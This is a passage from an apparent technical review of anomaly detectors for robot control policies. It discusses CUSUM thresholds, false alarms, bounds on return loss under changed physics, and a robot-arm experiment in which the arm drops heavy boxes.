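| Threshold | False alarms in normal operation | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of step scores | 50 flagged steps per 1,000 | logging, or starting a cheap second check |
| 99th percentile of step scores | 10 flagged steps per 1,000 | brief, harmless responses such as slowing down |
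| Highest normal score | rare, but dependent on the amount of data | emergency stops for sudden, extreme faults |
| Fixed CUSUM setting | different on every task | a robot whose normal scores are well known |
| 99th percentile of each episode's highest CUSUM sum | 1 episode in 100 | lasting faults, when an alarm ends the run |

A limit on false alarms per episode is much stricter than the same limit per step. If false alarms are independent, a detector that scores single steps can flag only about 1 normal step in 100,000 to keep 99% of normal 1,000-step episodes free of alarms. The 20 calibration episodes per policy in the November study provide at most 20,000 steps, too few to find the threshold for that rate.

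Setting a threshold from each episode's highest sum also takes many episodes. With only 20, about 1 new episode in 21 will exceed even the highest of those sums. That is enough to limit false alarms to roughly 5% of episodes, but a 1% limit requires at least 100.

The November study used a rule of this kind for DEXTER with CUSUM, taking the highest sum from each episode and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. This version took 131.8 steps to sound the alarm, compared with 46.4 for plain DEXTER, although their AUROCs were almost equal (0.900 and 0.905). The CUSUM version still flagged 4.2% of normal steps, perhaps because a sum that crosses the threshold tends to stay above it.

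The CUSUM rule of Nasvytis and colleagues subtracts only the average normal score at each step, with no extra allowance. In normal operation, the sum therefore has no tendency to return to zero and tends to move further from it the longer a run lasts. A threshold set on 200-step episodes would cause more false alarms in 1,000-step ones.

A single threshold also works poorly if some phases of a robot's movement are much harder to predict than others. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives each driving mode its own CUSUM threshold. This shortened the detection delay compared with one global threshold, at the same or a lower false-alarm rate. A walking robot could have one threshold for contact with the ground and another for time in the air, so that impacts don't hide a weak motor during the rest of the stride.

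Researchers can compare detectors fairly by adjusting their thresholds so that all have the same average time between false alarms. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) did this for three versions of CUSUM, which then took 3, 5 and 8 samples to raise an alarm. The delays of 4 steps for RIQN and 12.5 for PEDM would show which is faster only if both detectors had been matched in this way and tested on the same faults.

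## Can a change damage the return and still go unseen?

A change in the physics can halve the return while almost every step still looks normal. A forward model's score measures how surprising a single step is, but the return also includes everything that follows from that step. A rare slip that ends a run therefore lowers the return a great deal while producing few large residuals. A slightly heavier leg may barely affect the return, even though it produces a residual at every step.

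### From one altered step to a lower return

Suppose a frozen policy runs under both normal and altered physics, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The altered physics can change how likely each next state is from a given state. Let p be the largest share of probability that shifts from some next states to others, over all starting states. If a robot that never fell now has a 1% chance of falling at each step, p is 0.01.

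Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the discounted return can then fall by at most

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Under the two versions of the physics, the state distributions share at least 1 − p of their probability after one step and at least (1 − p)ᵗ after t steps. The expected reward at step t can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives the paper's bound.

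The original simulation lemma, from 2002, limits the loss to γp / (1 − γ)². It adds a new error of p at every step, as though the same probability could move each time. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, it allows a loss of 99 out of a possible 100, while the newer bound allows about 50. Lobel and Parr also show that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because the loss equals it in one simple example.

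### A fall without warning

In that example, a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it is upright and nothing after it falls. Under normal physics it never falls, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the altered physics gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

The loss is so large because the expected future return is 100 for an upright robot and 0 for a fallen one. A 1% chance of falling at each step reduces the expected return by about 1 per step, as much as the reward for that step. Without discounting, the expected return of a 1,000-step episode would drop from 1,000 to about 100.

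Every step before the fall follows the normal physics exactly, so a forward model has nothing to detect. The last column of the table gives the best AUROC that any detector could reach on the steps up to and including the fall.

| Chance of falling per step | Average steps until the fall | Discounted return | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fall | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 0.5005 |
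| 1% | 100 | 50 | 0.505 |
| 5% | 20 | 17 | 0.525 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 0.55 |

A drop in floor friction could damage the return and go almost unseen if it is just large enough to make a runner's feet slip during the hardest pushes. If each slip causes a fall, the return collapses even though most transitions haven't changed.

The fall produces a very large residual, so the monitor raises an alarm, but only once the robot is on the ground. A published AUROC could hide this problem. Suppose an experiment scores 334 steps after the onset and the chance of falling is 1% per step. On average, the robot spends about 71% of those steps on the floor, where a detector can easily recognise its state as abnormal. The AUROC could then reach 0.86 even if the detector never gave a warning before a fall.

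### What the bound leaves open

The bound is of little use for predicting how much a heavier limb will reduce the return. In a deterministic simulator, even a tiny change in mass is certain to produce a slightly different next state. So all the probability moves, which makes p equal to 1, and the bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100 whether the mass has risen by 0.1% or doubled.

Noise tightens the bound only a little. For the motor-driven point mass, a 10% rise in mass shifts the residual by 0.45 standard deviations, so p is about 0.18. The bound then allows a loss of 95, although the actual loss could be negligible.

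The calculation doesn't account for how much each next state matters to the task. Landing a foot a centimetre early may not affect a runner, but it may end the run if it happens at the edge of a step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result and suggests that further improvement must come from changing what a simulator learns rather than from analysing the bound more closely.

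A monitor could account for consequences by comparing the value, or expected future return, of the predicted and observed states. In the falling example, the two values differ by 100 at the moment of the fall. Many training methods already produce a value estimate, but it is learned under normal physics and may be wrong in the unfamiliar states where it matters most. The monitor still wouldn't predict a fall that follows a normal step.

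### The surprising loss on Hopper

Danesh and Fern reported returns alongside their detection results in 2021. An early version of their paper, which averages results over four sensor faults, shows that similar detection scores can accompany very different losses in return. RIQN had an AUROC of 0.91 on both CartPole and LunarLander, but the faults reduced the return by 14% on CartPole and 35% on LunarLander. On two simulated F-16 autopilots, the AUROC was 0.92 for holding airspeed and 0.91 for holding altitude, and the return fell by 5% and 30% respectively.

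The later version adds changes in the dynamics, including gravity ranging from 9.8 to 10.5 metres per second squared. It reports that Hopper's return fell from 2,678 to 1,474, a 45% loss from an increase in gravity of at most 7%.

That loss is hard to explain if the hopper stays upright, because at the same take-off speed a 7% rise in gravity shortens each flight by just under 7%. Falling could reduce the return much more, especially if the policy had learned a gait close to the limit of its balance. If the change begins at a uniformly random moment, the hopper has on average collected half its normal return, about 1,339, by then, so to finish with 1,474 it could earn only about a tenth of its normal reward after the onset. But Danesh and Fern say they chose changes that would not make the robot fail soon after the onset, and some of the gravity values in their range are barely above normal.

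The losses for other faults also look unusually similar. Ant's return is 3,297 in the normal environment and between 1,955 and 2,195 under all eight types of fault. Tuning the faults to have similar effects could produce that pattern, but this would be difficult with a gravity range that includes changes close to zero.

The code's public documentation doesn't resolve the question. The description of the benchmark, *Anomalous RL Environments*, covers only the four sensor faults and mentions new types of anomaly as future work. The documentation for *recurrent implicit quantile networks*, the code for Danesh and Fern's (2021) detector, doesn't describe a gravity setting either. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, the benchmark code was last changed in October 2021, before the version of the paper with the gravity tests.

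The Hopper figure therefore remains unconfirmed and is weak evidence that a small physical change can ruin a policy. For comparison, Robust Gymnasium's *Robust MuJoCo Tasks*, a set of tests for policies under disturbance, includes an Ant setting with wind and gravity of 14.715, about 50% above normal. Running a Hopper policy at several gravity values between 9.8 and 10.5, and recording the return and number of falls, would help check the 2021 result.

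### A heavy box in a robot's grip

The 2024 robot-arm experiment by Haider and colleagues gives better evidence, because it measures physical harm as well as return. The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It receives 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the target, but not the box's weight. The reward is −1 for each step until the box reaches the target and 0 while it is there.

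After training the policy for 3 million steps, the researchers froze it and recorded 100 normal episodes to train three detectors. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: a box twice as large in every dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a box moving at 0.25 metres per second. A drop counted as dangerous if the box fell more than 10 centimetres.

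| Change | Average return | Dangerous drops | PEDM's AUROC | Drops PEDM warned of in time | Drops the LSTM warned of in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | −48.5 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 94% |
| Heavy box | −19.4 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 13% |
| Sphere | −34.0 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 69% |
| Box near the edge | −20.2 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 67% |
| Moving box | −47.0 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 32% |

With the normal box, the average return was −7.0 and there were no dangerous drops. The heavy box caused 30 drops but only 18 failed episodes, so in at least 12 episodes the arm dropped the box and still delivered it. A record of successes alone would have missed those drops. Average return is also a poor measure of danger here. It was slightly better for the heavy box than for the box near the edge, although the heavy box fell more than twice as often.

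The three detectors had similar AUROCs for the heavy box: 0.78 for PEDM, 0.77 for the LSTM and 0.76 for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal state. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps, they would have had to flag 76% to 87% of the normal ones.

### Steps before the arm touches the box

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Haider and colleagues labelled every step of a heavy-box episode as anomalous, but the box's weight can't affect the arm until the gripper touches it, so no detector could recognise the steps before contact as anomalous.

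The steps before the arm grips the box probably explain only part of the low AUROC. A normal return of −7.0 means the arm delivers the box after about seven steps, so it must grip the box even sooner. The big box's return of −48.5 means an episode has at least 49 steps, so the approach takes up at most about a seventh of it. If a detector recognised every later step, its AUROC would still be about 0.93.

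The steps after delivery may account for much of the rest, because the extra weight has little effect on the motion once the arm holds the box still at the target. A more useful test would score the lift, the transport and the holding phase separately.

### The last useful moment to intervene

Haider and colleagues measured how early a warning must come to prevent a dangerous drop. They reran each episode with such a drop from exactly the same starting conditions, let the policy run until one step before the drop, then commanded the arm not to move. If the box still fell, they reran the episode and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until stopping the arm prevented the drop.

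Stopping the arm could prevent the drop in all 30 cases with the heavy box, but the arm had to stop an average of 18.9 steps beforehand. Holding still probably doesn't help once a heavy box is in the air, because the box can keep slipping through the fingers. If so, the arm would have to stop before lifting the box more than 10 centimetres. In some episodes, it may have to stop before the gripper even touches the box, when the motion provides no evidence of the box's weight.

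PEDM raised an alarm in time for 13 of the 30 drops, the LSTM for 4 and the nearest-state detector for 3. PEDM's advantage is much clearer here than in the AUROCs, which differ by at most 0.02. An early alarm depends on the few steps around the grip and lift, and those steps have little weight in an average over the whole episode.

With the moving box, the result also depends on how the arm responds to a warning. PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but it warned in time of only 29% of the drops. Holding the arm still could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, because the box kept moving. The published rate corresponds to 20 timely warnings, so PEDM warned in time of about three quarters of those 27. A better response, such as following the box and lowering it gently, might have prevented more drops with the same detector.

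### Alarms for changes that do no harm

PEDM also raised an alarm in 56% of the heavy-box episodes without a dangerous drop, or about 39 of 70. Stopping the arm at every alarm would have prevented 13 drops, missed 17 and interrupted those 39 episodes. The LSTM raised an alarm in 54% of the episodes without a dangerous drop, and the nearest-state detector in 40%.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with the rates of timely warning, because an alarm before a drop counted only if it came early enough, while an alarm in a harmless episode counted whenever it came. Some of the interrupted episodes would have failed even without a drop. But only 18 heavy-box episodes failed in total, so at least 21 of PEDM's 39 unnecessary alarms came in episodes where the arm delivered the box safely.

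Whether such an alarm is an error depends on what the detector is for. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* defines a transition as out of distribution if its probability differs from the one in training. By that definition, an alarm for a heavy box is correct even if the arm carries it perfectly. Haider and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should not intervene when the environment changes slightly and the policy can still do its task. They conclude that the detectors are very sensitive to change but poor at telling dangerous changes from harmless ones.

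Lowering the threshold can't solve this, because it produces more alarms for harmless changes as well as harmful ones. An engineer can make the alarms for harmless changes less disruptive, for example by having the arm slow down or test the weight of the box close to the table. The arm would stop completely only if this second check also indicated a problem.

### Return and detection on the same scale

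To find changes that are both harmful and hard to detect, an experimenter would have to plot return and detection over the same range of masses, friction coefficients or motor strengths. None of these detection studies does this. Haider and colleagues measured both, but with only one size of each change. Nasvytis and colleagues graded their noise by how much it reduced the return, but they didn't grade changes to a physical parameter this way.

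In the July 2026 benchmark, Mittag and colleagues tested five strengths of dynamics scaling but reported a return only for the unchanged environment, where the lander averaged about 230. Their recordings include the reward at every step, so the same runs could show how much return was lost at each strength. In their later study of six tasks, they graded faults by their effect on the recorded data, not on the return. A fault at the lowest level could therefore have reduced the return much more than one at the highest level.

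The two curves can have very different shapes. Suppose a motor can lift with at most 15 newtons of force and must raise a 1-kilogram box half a metre within 3 seconds. The forward model has learned how fast this box accelerates at full force, and its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.01 metres per second.

| Mass of the box | Speed gained per 0.05-second step | Residual | Time to lift the box |
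|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kg | 0.260 m/s | 0 | 0.44 s |
| 1.1 kg | 0.192 m/s | −0.068 m/s | 0.51 s |
| 1.5 kg | 0.010 m/s | −0.250 m/s | 2.2 s |
| 1.6 kg | 0 | −0.260 m/s | never |

A 10% heavier box shifts the residual by almost seven standard deviations, so a detector can find the change in one step, but the lift takes only 0.07 seconds longer. Increasing the box's mass from 1.5 to 1.6 kilograms hardly changes the residual, yet the task goes from success to complete failure. A larger residual therefore doesn't mean a proportionally larger loss of return.

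Here an engineer could calculate the limit directly, since 15 newtons can't lift more than 1.53 kilograms. The monitor could estimate the mass from the residuals and raise an alarm only near that limit. A running robot has no simple formula for the limit, but an engineer could run the policy in simulation at many masses and record where its return begins to fall.

### Monitoring the reward as well

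Monitoring the reward avoids some alarms about harmless changes, because the reward stays almost the same when the policy handles a change well. In the framework that Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, detectors can use recorded rewards, and CUSUM can run on the difference between expected and actual reward.

For example, a runner at 5 metres per second might receive a reward of 4.85 per step. If a weak motor slows it to 4.5 metres per second with the same commands, the reward drops to 4.35. If the reward normally varies by 1 from step to step and these variations are independent, the delay rule gives a detection delay of 55 steps at one false alarm per 1,000 steps. The actual delay would be longer because rewards within a stride are correlated.

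Haider and colleagues point out that the reward is usually unavailable once a system is in use. A simulator provides the exact positions of the box and the target, while a real robot may have to estimate them with a camera. Some rewards are easier to measure than others. A running robot's speed and motor commands may be available on board, but a person may have to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly.

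The reward can also change too late to give warning. In the falling example it stays at 1 until the robot falls, so it gives no more warning than the forward model. In the box task it is −1 at every step before delivery, however securely the arm holds the box. A reward monitor could detect that delivery was taking longer than usual, but not that the box was beginning to slip.

Detecting a change from the success rate takes even longer. The heavy box reduced successes from 99 to 82 in 100. According to the delay rule, applied to whole episodes, CUSUM would take about 19 episodes to detect that change, with one false alarm per 1,000 episodes. By then the arm would have dropped the box about six times. No drops occurred in the 100 normal episodes, so a sensor that reported dangerous drops directly could raise an alarm at the first one, after three or four episodes on average. Preventing that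 first drop would still require a signal from the motion itself.
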